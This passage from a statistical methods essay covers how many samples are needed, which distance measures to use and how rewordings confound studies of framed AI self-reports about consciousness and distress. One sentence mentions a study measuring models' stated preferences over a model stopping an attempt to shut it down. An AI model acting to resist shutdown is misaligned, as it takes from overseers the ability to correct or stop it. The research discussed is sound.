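| 5 percent | 430 | 140 | 49 | 27 |

A rise from 5 percent takes fewer answers to detect because a share near zero varies less between samples. The smallest figures are rough, and an exact test would need somewhat more answers.

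These numbers are much larger than the floor alone would suggest. With 100 answers per condition, the total variation floor for an evenly split yes-or-no question is 0.056. A rise from 50 to 60 percent is a distance of 0.10, almost twice the floor, yet a test would detect it only about 29 percent of the time. With 25 answers per condition, a share that starts at 50 percent has to reach about 86 percent for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

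Prompts A and B differ by more than most framings probably do, yet 25 answers are still not quite enough to detect the difference reliably. If assertions really rise from 8 to 36 percent, a repeat of the experiment would find a significant difference only about two times in three. Small studies also exaggerate the shifts they find, because a difference tends to reach significance only when chance has enlarged it.

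Testing many questions requires even more answers. If a questionnaire has 20 questions and the researcher applies the Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent on any one of them takes about 740 answers per condition instead of 390. Ratings spread evenly across a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and detecting a half-point rise in their average takes about 250 answers per condition without the correction.

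The choice of statistic matters less than the number of answers. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 observations per sample, a test based on Jensen–Shannon divergence had 27 percent power and one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence had 32 percent. But the Kullback–Leibler test also gave false alarms up to 7.1 percent of the time, compared with about 4.3 percent for Jensen–Shannon, so part of its extra power came from reporting differences too readily.

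Some published formulas give much smaller numbers because they assume that the two distributions are already known exactly, whereas a study of self-reports has to estimate them and doesn't know whether they differ at all. One of these formulas is the Bhattacharyya bound, which needed only 26 answers to tell A from B. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound based on the divergence. For a divergence of d bits and an error rate of ε, ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2) answers are always enough, which is 38 for A and B at an error rate of 5 percent.

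Richter and colleagues also show that discarding information raises the number of replies needed for the guarantee. If a reader guesses the prompt separately from each reply and then takes a majority vote, that number becomes 2 ln(1/ε)/d², or about 460 for A and B, because the vote counts a weak hint as much as a conclusive reply.

Libovický measured how many answers are needed before comparisons with human survey data stabilise. The mean squared difference between average answers came within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 samples. Kullback–Leibler divergence took several hundred, probably because it depends on the share of every option, including rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the number needed. These figures show when an estimate becomes stable, and 100 answers may still be too few to detect a small difference between two framings.

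### More options take more answers

For equally likely options, the total variation floor is √((k − 1)/(πn)), so it grows with the number of options. For a wellbeing scale with 100 equally likely values and 25 answers per condition, the formula gives 1.12, but total variation distance can't exceed 1. Most values would appear in neither batch, and few in both.

In *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) use "missing mass" to mean the total probability of outputs absent from a sample, and explain that it makes two distributions look further apart than they are. Merging outputs into broad categories makes them look closer together. For a family of measures that includes Jensen–Shannon divergence, they find that the two errors balance when the number of categories grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many answers would justify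 only twice as many categories. This is useful for clustering free text by meaning, where the number of clusters is arbitrary, but less relevant to categories such as assertion and denial, which a researcher chooses for their content.

*A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) gives the number of answers needed, in the worst case, to tell whether two unknown distributions over k options are equal or at least ε apart in total variation distance. For a verdict that is correct at least two thirds of the time, this number is proportional to the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε². At a distance of 0.1, the second term is larger unless there are more than 10,000 options. While the second term is larger, halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of answers needed, and quadrupling the number of options doubles it.

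Estimating the distance takes more answers than testing whether it is zero, because an estimate has to add up all the discrepancies, including many small ones, while a single clear discrepancy is enough to reject equality. According to Canonne, deciding whether a distance is below one value or above another takes a number of answers proportional to k/log k for k options. Going from 100 to 1,000 options then multiplies the number of answers needed by almost seven, compared with about three for the test of equality. These results describe how the number grows but don't provide usable constants, so they can't replace the table above for planning a study.

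### Estimating the floor and correcting for it

A permutation test is the simplest way to find the floor, because the reshuffles used to compute the p-value also give the average distance expected when nothing has changed. It handles rare answers correctly and needs no extra answers from the model.

Another approach is to compare a condition with itself. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* did this by splitting questionnaire data from 85 people into random halves 2,000 times and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the halves on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances served as a reference for judging simulated answers from language models.

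| Questionnaire | Average distance between human halves | 95 percent of splits | Average distance from models to humans | Central 95 percent of model setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings about two ethnic groups | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average setup was well outside the range of the human halves, but the best setups were inside it. The reference also favors the models, because each half had only 42 or 43 people, while most comparisons with a model used all 85. Full-sized human samples would differ by about 30 percent less, or roughly 0.035 and 0.02, because the floor falls with the square root of the sample size.

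Split halves have another weakness when replies vary more under one condition than the other. Splitting the 25 replies to A gives an average total variation distance of about 0.08, because nearly all of them are denials. Splitting the replies to B gives about 0.20. A researcher who split only the more uniform condition would set the floor too low. With a language model, researchers can easily avoid both problems by collecting a second full batch under each condition, which also reveals differences between sessions, such as those caused by an unannounced update to the model.

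A fixed number of answers is most useful when split equally between the two conditions. With 50 answers, a split of 10 and 40 raises the Jensen–Shannon floor by 56 percent compared with 25 and 25. Adding answers to only one of two equal batches has limited benefit, because even an unlimited number would at most halve the floor.

Unequal sizes also make distances harder to compare across studies. In *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, Shade and Altmann (2023) found that, for versions of the divergence that emphasise common words, the bias is smallest when one text is about 2.4 times as long as the other and rises again beyond that ratio. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's formula, the floor keeps falling as one sample grows. The two results disagree about very unequal samples, but in both, the floor depends on the ratio of the sizes.

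Subtracting the floor from the observed total variation distance can greatly underestimate a real shift. Suppose the true share of assertions rises from 50 to 60 percent and each condition has 25 answers. The true distance is 0.10, the average observed distance is about 0.14, and the floor is 0.11, so subtraction leaves only 0.03. Subtraction removes too much because, when there is a real shift, noise increases the distance in some samples and reduces it in others, and these effects partly cancel.

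Subtracting the floor works much better for Jensen–Shannon divergence, as long as no option is rare. In the same example, the true divergence is 0.0073 bits, the average estimate is about 0.022, and subtracting the floor of 0.0144 leaves 0.0075. Individual results will often be negative. A researcher who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

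The correction also requires knowing how many kinds of reply the model could have given. A and B produced three kinds between them, but if B occasionally produces hedges and none appeared in the sample, the right number is four.

Smoothing deals with unseen answers by adding a small amount to every count. Liu and colleagues show that this can improve estimates when there are many options. One method they study, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, adds one half to each count. For A and D, it reduces the total variation distance only from 0.12 to 0.11 but cuts the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.100 to 0.046 bits, mostly because much of that divergence came from a few rare replies. A study that uses smoothing also needs to report the unsmoothed result.

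More elaborate corrections help mainly when there are about as many options as answers. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) prove in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* that, in this situation, the best estimator of Kullback–Leibler divergence does about as well with n answers as the simple one does with n ln n. With 1,000 answers, the best estimator therefore does about as well as the simple one does with almost 7,000. With a handful of options and plenty of answers, the simple estimator is already close to the best possible.

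When token probabilities are available for a one-token answer, one query per condition can replace hundreds of samples, and the comparison can detect shifts of almost any size.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap misleads near zero

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new batches from the observed answers, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The middle 95 percent of the recalculated values often serves as a confidence interval. This works for many statistics, but it can make a distance look significant when nothing has changed.

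In the comparison of A and D, for example, each bootstrap round draws 25 replies with replacement from the 25 observed under A, and another 25 from those observed under D. The recalculated distance is zero only if the round leaves out both assertions from A and all three replies from D that were hedges or "other", which happens about 0.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval, 0.04 to 0.28, therefore excludes zero, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.48 for the same distance.

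The bootstrap treats the observed batches as the true distributions. Those batches already differ partly by chance, and resampling adds more noise. Because the distance can't be negative, even two batches with identical counts would produce bootstrap distances that average about the size of the floor.

Sommerfeld and Munk explain why the ordinary bootstrap fails when the two distributions are equal. The bootstrap works when a small change in the shares changes the statistic in a smooth, nearly straight-line way. But when the distributions are equal, the Wasserstein distance has a corner, like the graph of |t| at t = 0. Total variation distance is a special case of Wasserstein distance and has the same problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence has no corner there, but it is flat at zero, which also makes the ordinary bootstrap fail. The bootstrap can still estimate the divergence's bias, as DeDeo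 and colleagues suggest, by measuring how much resampling raises the value.

Sommerfeld and Munk describe two fixes. The first is to draw fewer answers than the original batch contained, although they don't specify how many fewer. The second is to apply the resampled errors to the formula for how the distance behaves at the corner. A permutation test is simpler than either for testing whether anything changed.

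Their theory also gives confidence intervals for distances clearly above zero, where the corner no longer matters. They applied it to gut bacteria from three people, each sampled four times. Samples from the same person at different times usually differed significantly, so a test of equality was of little use. The intervals showed that samples from the same person differed less than samples from different people.

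For a few coded categories, an interval around each signed change in share is often enough. A signed change can be positive or negative, so it doesn't have the corner at zero that an absolute change has. Combining the Wilson intervals for A and B gives a rise in assertions of between 5 and 48 percentage points. The shift is probably real, but 25 answers per prompt leave its size very uncertain.

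## Whether a reworded question should count as a new condition

More answers would narrow the interval for prompts A and B, but only for those two exact wordings. If Šekrst had asked "Do you have consciousness?" instead of "Are you conscious?", the shares might have been different.

A reworded question is by definition a new condition, but researchers disagree about whether the difference it produces is a finding or a nuisance. Some ask whether two exact prompts produce the same distribution of answers, which a chi-square or permutation test checks. Others ask whether a framing shifts the answers more than a harmless rewording does.

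Whether a reworded question should count as a new condition depends on the claim. A company that has edited a product's system prompt needs to know whether that exact edit changed the answers. A researcher who concludes that mentioning a third party makes a model deny having experiences is making a claim about many possible sentences, but may have tested only one.

### Noise that more answers can't remove

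Suppose a researcher writes m wordings of each framing and collects n answers to each wording. The true share of assertions varies between wordings of the same framing with a standard deviation of τ, and the average share is p. The typical error in the estimated effect of the framing is then about:

√((2/m) × (τ² + p(1 − p)/n))

Collecting more answers per wording shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term, so reducing the τ² term requires more wordings. The table shows the error when the average share is 50 percent and τ is 10 percentage points.

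| Wordings per framing | Answers per wording | Answers per framing | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

A hundred answers spread over ten wordings are more informative about the framing than 10,000 answers to one wording.

### Comparing a new prompt with its nearest rewording

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm give an extreme example in *Testing for LLM response differences*. They asked a small Llama 3 model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" 168,700 times, and asked a near-identical question just as often. The model answered "Yes" 87.0 percent of the time to the first wording and 94.8 percent to the second. This 7.8-point difference is about a hundred times the noise floor, so an ordinary test rejects equality. A study would need only about 210 answers per wording to detect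 the difference four times in five.

The paper introduces the example as writing "R.A." instead of "RA", but the second wording in this experiment also replaced "great" with "a great man", which some readers might take as asking about Fisher's character rather than his work.

Acharyya and colleagues regard such a result as statistically significant but of no practical interest to the user. Their remedy is to compare the new prompt with a whole set of rewordings:

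1. List rewordings of the original question that should count as the same question, and draw m of them at random.
2. Collect n answers to each rewording and to the new prompt.
3. Find the rewording whose share of "Yes" is closest to the new prompt's share.
4. Report a change only if the gap between those two shares is larger than a chosen threshold.

With too few rewordings, a harmless new wording can look like a real change because the sample contains nothing similar. Suppose the true shares for harmless wordings are spread evenly over a range of 20 points, and the new wording lies at the edge of that range. Each sampled rewording then has a one in four chance of being within 5 points of the new wording, so the chance that none of m rewordings is that close is 0.75 to the power m. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes 11 rewordings, or 59 if the threshold is 1 point instead of 5.

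Adding rewordings can also hide a real change. Each estimated share contains sampling noise, so every extra rewording is another chance for a share to land close to the new prompt's by accident. The number of answers per rewording therefore has to grow faster than the square of the number of rewordings. The proven limit on false alarms includes a term of 2m/√n, where m is the number of rewordings and n is the number of answers to each. For ten rewordings, this term falls below 5 percent only when n is more than 160,000. The limit is conservative, and a smaller study may well have an acceptable error rate, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

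For the Fisher question, the rewordings combined different titles, forms of the name, verbs and professions. In one run with a budget of five million answers, the procedure gave 26 rewordings, 192,307 answers to each, and a threshold of 8.5 points. The test greatly reduced the unwanted rejections for "R.A." and could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It was less sensitive to a change to "geneticist", because the share of "Yes" answers was closer to that of the rewordings. Generating all the answers took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200.

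The model ran at a temperature of 1.9 in this experiment. A "Yes" share of 90 percent at that temperature would be over 98 percent at temperature 1, so differences between rewordings near the top of the range would be much smaller there. The variation between rewordings measured at one temperature therefore doesn't apply at another.

The method covers only yes-or-no answers. Acharyya and colleagues mention that total variation distance could extend it to other answers, but they prove nothing about a test that uses it. They also ran an ordinary test on free-text descriptions of Fisher's greatness, and the dots in "R.A." again produced too many rejections.

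Relying on the nearest rewording also makes the test fragile. If one rewording on the list changes the question's meaning, any new prompt with a similar share will pass as harmless. And the test compares only one new prompt with the rewordings, so it can't show whether other wordings of the new framing would have the same effect.

### Whether framings shift answers more than rewordings do

The best evidence that framings matter more than rewordings comes from a study of stated preferences, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The researchers then repeated the experiment on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with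 light rewordings such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one.

Rewording produced a significant shift in 3 of 30 comparisons (10 percent), and changing the context produced one in 22 of 60 (37 percent). With a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30, so this is weak evidence that rewording had any effect. However, a second test, which used the countries' ranks and corrected for multiple comparisons, showed an effect of rewording in 8.9 percent of comparisons and of context in 35.6 percent.

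Statistical significance depends partly on the number of answers, so it is better to compare changes in the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") on subjective traits. Rewording the question changed this gap by at most 0.33 places, while the gap varied by 2.0 places across contexts.

But a single alternative wording can't show how much results vary from one rewording to another. This one also changed only the task instructions, not the questions about the countries. The main finding held with the new wording, but the number of significant context comparisons rose from 22 to 31 of 60. Trhlik and colleagues also measured preferences over outcomes that included the model stopping an attempt to shut it down, but they didn't repeat that experiment with other wordings.

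*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that simulate people in experiments. In all four combinations of model and study, scores varied less across three paraphrases than across four prompt designs. The unequal numbers slightly exaggerate this difference, because four versions drawn from the same pool would have a range about 20 percent wider than three. Paraphrasing still changed the scores by up to 13.3 points.

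Other studies have found much larger effects of wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' choices changed when the same options were described as gains or as losses. The size of this framing effect varied by 7 to 50 points across the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model. Each version had 60 answers per framing, so sampling noise could explain the 7-point variation but not the 50-point one.

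*AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how assertive prompts sway models' answers about African-language content, measured one framing effect with three families of prompts and found effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. Resampling both the questions and the families gave an average of 30.4 points, with an interval from 20.7 to 42.0. The interval nearly matches the range of the three results because a bootstrap that draws three families with replacement will draw only the lowest family one time in 27, or about 3.7 percent of the time, and only the highest equally often. Both percentages exceed the 2.5 percent that the interval cuts off at each end. Three families are enough to show that the size of the effect is uncertain, but too few to predict the effect with a fourth.

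Rewording can even remove an effect. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 units further to the economic right in Spanish than in English. With reworded questions, the difference was −0.03. For Qwen-2.5, rewording turned a difference of zero into a leftward shift of 1.5 units. GPT-3.5's shift between English and French shrank from 4.8 units to 2.6.

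In these studies, rewording often changed the size of a large framing effect but usually not its direction. A result from one wording per framing is therefore weak support for a statement such as "this framing raises assertions by 28 points", even with thousands of answers.

### Questionnaires about the model itself

The most direct evidence on self-reports comes from Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They built the Pinocchio Inventory, a questionnaire with two scales of 24 statements each. Scale A covers claims assistants usually deny, such as distress and loss of control, and scale B covers claims they usually accept, such as warmth and a sense of meaning.

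Every statement had three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same trait. For example, the paraphrase of "Unable to relax" was "I find it hard to relax," and the new statement was "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong." The experimenters gave all three versions to 41 models, and each model answered each statement once, in a fresh conversation. The table shows how closely the models' scores matched between two administrations.

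| What the experimenters compared | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| One statement, asked twice in the same words in one session | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| One statement, asked again in the same words after eight months | 0.56 on average |
| A whole scale, same words after eight months | 0.93 |
| A whole scale, different versions of the statements | 0.84 |
| A whole scale, neutral framing against a framing about "functional analogs" of feelings | 0.60 for A, 0.43 for B |

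A model's answers to a single statement vary a lot even when the wording stays the same. Averaging over 24 statements removes much of that noise, along with the quirks of particular sentences. With this averaging, most of the differences between models remain across different versions of the statements. Asking about the model's own functional analog of each feeling changes the order of the models much more, which is consistent with this framing having a larger effect than rewording.

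Statistics for individual statements replicated poorly. The experimenters calculated how much models differed on each statement when answering as themselves, relative to how much they differed when simulating a person. This figure correlated with its value in an earlier study at 0.54 for identical statements, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new statements. A finding that models suppress a particular claim may therefore apply mostly to the exact sentence tested.

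However, the correlations show only whether models keep their positions relative to one another. They would stay the same if a rewording raised every model's rating by two points, so they can't show that any one model's answers did not change, which is what a comparison of two conditions needs to establish.

### Several wordings for each framing

A study can test a framing against rewording by treating each wording as one observation of the framing:

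1. Write at least four wordings of each framing before collecting any answers.
2. Collect the same number of answers to each wording, in fresh conversations.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of wordings, and average the distances within framings and between framings separately.
4. Subtract the average within framings from the average between them.
5. Shuffle the framing labels among the wordings, keeping all the answers to each wording together, and recalculate the difference each time.

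Suppose the share of assertions is 10, 16, 22 and 24 percent for four wordings of one framing, and 28, 34, 40 and 46 percent for four wordings of another. The total variation distance averages 0.09 between two wordings of the same framing and 0.19 between two wordings of different framings. There are 35 ways to split eight wordings into two groups of four, and no other split gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. A researcher who tried only one wording of each framing could find a shift of anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points.

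The same steps also work for answers other than yes or no, with Jensen–Shannon divergence or, for ratings, Wasserstein distance. Sampling noise inflates the distances both within and between framings, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it.

Shuffling individual answers in a permutation test, instead of whole wordings, would be the same mistake as counting repeated answers from one conversation separately. But shuffling whole wordings means that the number of wordings limits how small the p-value can be. With three wordings per framing there are only ten splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however many answers are collected.

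If the framing is a separate passage placed before the question, a more efficient design uses the same wordings of the question under both framings. If a wording raises the rate of assertions equally under both framings, its effect cancels out. The test compares the two framings within each wording, and each reshuffle swaps the framing labels for a random subset of the wordings. The test needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because five allow only 32 arrangements and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.063.

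### Who decides which rewordings are harmless

All of these designs are open to the objection that the researcher chooses the rewordings. A broad list makes the distances within each framing large and can hide a real shift, while a list that changes little more than punctuation makes almost any framing look important. Acharyya and colleagues counted "biostatistician" as a harmless substitute for "statistician" but "geneticist" as a change of question. That choice is defensible, but another researcher could classify the words differently.

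Wrongly treating a single paraphrase as harmless can dominate the result. In a test in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, *AfriSyCo* found that a paraphrase reduced one model's choice of the target answer from 70.8 to 4.2 percent. Counting that paraphrase as the same condition would give a distance of 0.67 within one framing, and few framing effects would stand out against it.

The choice is even harder for questions about consciousness, such as when "conscious" in prompt A becomes "have experiences" in prompt D. Plisiecki and colleagues found that paraphrased statements on scale B stayed connected to the rest of the scale only if they still described an experience. Statements rewritten in functional terms, beginning "I process", lost that connection, yet a researcher might choose such wording because it sounds more neutral.

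*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that denials of consciousness depend on particular words rather than on the concept. If so, averaging over wordings would hide that dependence. However, in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience, and the models consistently denied being sentient. Wording may matter less for models that answer so consistently, although a different framing could still change their answers.

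Researchers can at least limit their own control over how questions are reworded. Levy Yeyati and colleagues machine-translated each question into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English questions without anyone picking the new words. Translation can still change a question's meaning, however. For their official Spanish questionnaire, they checked every question for differences in meaning before looking at the answers. They flagged ten, and leaving those out didn't reverse any of the shifts between Spanish and English that had held up when they resampled the questions. A study of self-reports could ask independent readers to check each pair of wordings for differences in meaning before anyone sees the results.

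An experiment could show whether a disputed change of words has an effect of its own. A researcher could put "conscious" and "have experiences" into the same twenty sentence patterns and collect 25 answers to each of the 40 resulting questions, or 1,000 in total. If the swap moves the answers in the same direction in nearly all the patterns, it belongs in the study as a framing. If the direction varies from one pattern to the next, the swap behaves like ordinary rewording. Asking the same questions about a person or a dog would show whether the effect is specific to the model's reports about itself.

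A consistent shift in the answers wouldn't prove that the meaning had changed, since dots in a name could also have a consistent effect, so the readers' judgements matter too. The researcher has good reason to treat the two wordings as separate questions if readers see a difference in meaning and the answers shift consistently. If the answers shift but readers see no difference in meaning, neither wording safely supports a general claim about what the model reports.

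## What studies of framed self-reports found

Most studies of framed self-reports compare shares of yes answers or average ratings. The shifts are often so large that any of the measures would detect them. The choice of measure has more effect on how large the change looks and which answers seem to be involved, and the rules for sorting replies can matter just as much.

### Five framings of the same ten questions

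Besides prompts A to D, Šekrst put ten questions to the same OLMo 2 model in five framings. The model answered each question 25 times in each framing, for a total of 250 replies per framing. Eight questions were about inner life, such as whether the model was in pain or afraid of being shut down. The other two were controls, about whether it remembered previous conversations and whether it was made of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

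The bare framing was the question alone. The negated framing began with a statement that the model was a system with no inner life. In the other framings, the model had to continue a story about a chatbot, explain what had generated a quoted sentence, or complete a third-person report of how "the model" responded. The table gives the counts and the two distances from the bare framing.

| Framing | Assert | Deny | Hedge | Deflect | Other | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
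|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 20 | 147 | 4 | 5 | 74 | | |
| Story | 56 | 89 | 2 | 1 | 102 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Quotation | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 169 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Third person | 3 | 76 | 4 | 6 | 161 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Negated | 5 | 230 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Denial rates ranged from 2.4 percent in the quotation framing to 92.0 percent in the negated one. The 33.2-point difference between the bare and negated framings is a fairer measure of how much framing changes a self-report than the full 89.6-point spread, because only those two framings put the same question directly to the model. The quotation framing asked it to explain where a sentence came from, which is a different task from answering a question about itself.

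Total variation distance suits this comparison because the categories have no agreed order and the aim is to measure how many answers changed. It equals the increase in denial's share, 0.332, because denial was the only category that grew. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, the negated framing is further from the bare framing than the third-person framing is, but by total variation distance it is closer. The two total variation distances differ by only 0.02, which could easily be chance.

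The treatment of "other" replies has a much larger effect. The negated framing produced 83 more denials than the bare one, but only 15 fewer assertions. Most of the difference came from "other" replies, which fell by 63. Among replies with a clear verdict, the share of denials rose only from 88 to 98 percent. The negated framing therefore seems to have replaced unclassifiable replies with clear denials more often than it reversed a verdict.

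The keyword rule may also have produced some of the new denials, because it would count a reply that repeated "no inner life" from the prompt as a denial even if the reply went on to answer yes. Reading the replies by hand, as Šekrst did for the quoted assertions, would show how often this happened.

Denials were more common in the negated framing for all ten questions. Replies to the same question tend to be alike, so treating each question as one observation is safer. Even with only ten observations, the result supports a claim about the direction of the shift, because if the framing made no difference, all ten would shift in the same direction only about 0.2 percent of the time.

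The size of the shift is less certain. Šekrst's interval for the bare denial rate, 52.6 to 64.7 percent, accounts only for sampling error in the replies to these ten questions. If denial rates varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error for questions of this kind would be about 8 points instead of 3. The study also used only one wording of each framing.

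One of the controls suggests that the effect isn't specific to questions about inner life. Denials rose even for "Are you made of parameters?", where the correct answer is yes. All but 20 of the 250 replies in the negated framing were counted as denials, so at least 5 of the 25 replies to this question were. The negated framing may make "no" more likely whatever the question.

Formatting that users never see had an even larger effect. Chat assistants learn to respond to a template of hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed the template, denials fell from 58.8 to 36.0 percent in the bare framing and from 92.0 to 48.8 percent in the negated one. The gap between the two framings shrank from 33.2 to 12.8 points, close to the 12.4-point gap in the model before any assistant training. A framing's effect therefore depends on the rest of the condition, and results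 obtained with the template may not hold without it.

### Self-referential prompts and plain questions about consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found even larger shifts. Their main prompt, which didn't mention consciousness, told a model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model wrote a continuation, they asked what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was. In three control conditions, they asked the same question after a request to write about the history of the Roman Empire, after a request for ideas about consciousness, or with no earlier prompt.

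The experiment covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 50 trials per condition. Another language model judged whether each final answer clearly reported an experience. For six of the models, 66 to 100 percent of answers clearly reported one after the self-referential prompt, compared with 0 to 2 percent in the controls.

The total variation distance, which here is the change in the share of experience reports, was at least 0.66 for these six models. Four of them went from 0 percent with the question alone to 100 percent, so both total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence were at their maximum of 1. With only 50 trials, the true change for these four may be smaller, but it was probably at least 86 points, so no choice of measure would reverse the finding.

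For the seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, the conclusion depends on the control. It reported experience in every trial both after the self-referential prompt and with the question alone, but in 82 percent of trials after writing about Rome and 22 percent after the request for ideas about consciousness. The total variation distance from the self-referential condition is therefore 0 for the question alone and 0.78 for the request for ideas. Berg and colleagues suggest that the rate fell to 22 percent because mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training. Pooling all seven models would hide this exception, giving 95 percent after the self-referential prompt and 14 percent with the question alone.

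The two-way label can also group uncertain answers with denials. In one control reply, Claude 4 Opus wrote that it couldn't tell whether there was any experience. Berg and colleagues give this as an example of a denial, alongside GPT-4.1's statement that it has no consciousness. A separate category for uncertainty would show whether the prompt replaced denials or uncertain answers.

Kaiser and Enderby, who found the consistent denials mentioned earlier, asked open-weight models plain questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and told them to answer only "Yes" or "No". They read the probability of "Yes" instead of sampling answers. The table shows the average probability of "Yes" for questions about the model itself, with reasoning switched on for Qwen and GPT-OSS.

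| Model | 51 general questions | 82 on emotions | 14 on vision | 49 on other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

When the general questions were about humans instead, the averages were at least 0.94, so the models weren't just answering "No" to everything. The higher figures for the senses seem to come partly from models misreading the questions. For example, when Qwen was asked whether it could feel a smell change in intensity, its reasoning treated the question as being about people.

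GPT-OSS answered "No" to about 46 of the 51 general questions and "Yes" to about five, with near certainty each time. Its probabilities for these questions average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is about as large as it can be for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly all of them must be close to 0 or 1. The average therefore doesn't mean that the model doubted its own consciousness a little on every question.

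A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.10 on every question would have the same average as GPT-OSS, but the total variation distance between its answers to any two questions would be zero. For GPT-OSS, that distance would be near 1 for about 18 percent of randomly chosen pairs. The average therefore doesn't show whether a denial holds across many questions, which depends on how much the answers vary. With reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS's average rose to 0.25 and the standard deviation fell to 0.21, so its near certainty came partly from the reasoning.

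Kaiser and Enderby's results mostly agree with those of Berg and colleagues where the two studies' conditions are most alike, although Kaiser and Enderby describe the results as conflicting. Without a self-referential prompt, six of the seven models that Berg and colleagues tested also denied having experience. The studies also differ in that Berg and colleagues used commercial models, an open question and another model as judge, while Kaiser and Enderby used open-weight models, yes-or-no questions and token probabilities.

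A researcher could find out which difference matters by giving the same models both kinds of question, each with and without the self-referential prompt. Kaiser and Enderby plan to do part of this by combining the self-referential prompts with their own method. They suggest that the prompt may be needed to produce states that a model interprets as relevant to sentience.

### Distress ratings after a reset that changes nothing

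An average rating can describe one model's answers well and another's badly. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate how aversive it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

In one condition, the model could use a tool described as resetting its internal state and relieving "processing strain". In the control condition, it could run a neutral status check. Neither tool affected the task. Each model had ten runs per condition. Szeider compared the rating the model gave with each use of a tool to its next rating. The table also gives the standard deviation of the changes after a reset, calculated from the reported effect sizes.

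| Model | Resets | Average change after a reset | Standard deviation | Average change after a status check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | −0.38 | 1.0 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | −1.48 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | −1.52 | 1.2 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 159 | −1.38 | 2.3 | −0.57 |

The control matters because the models chose when to use the tools. If they tended to use them when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would probably be lower anyway. The extra drop after a reset was clear for Claude and Gemini, borderline for Grok (p = 0.05) and not significant for GPT-5.1 (p = 0.13). Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test, but the evidence against GPT-5.1 is weak. Its ratings were only about 2 before a reset, so they had little room to fall.

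The average change is the right statistic for testing whether the description brought reported relief, because relief has a direction and the ratings come in natural pairs. Wasserstein distance would not overturn the result, since it can't be smaller than the change in the average. However, it would ignore the pairing, and sampling noise could make it positive even for the status check.

Claude's and Grok's ratings fell by similar amounts on average, but Claude's changes were much more consistent. Ratings are whole numbers, so Claude's standard deviation of 0.5 means that nearly every reset lowered its rating by one or two points. Grok's changes varied so much that few were close to its average fall of 1.4 points. A histogram of the changes would show this difference.

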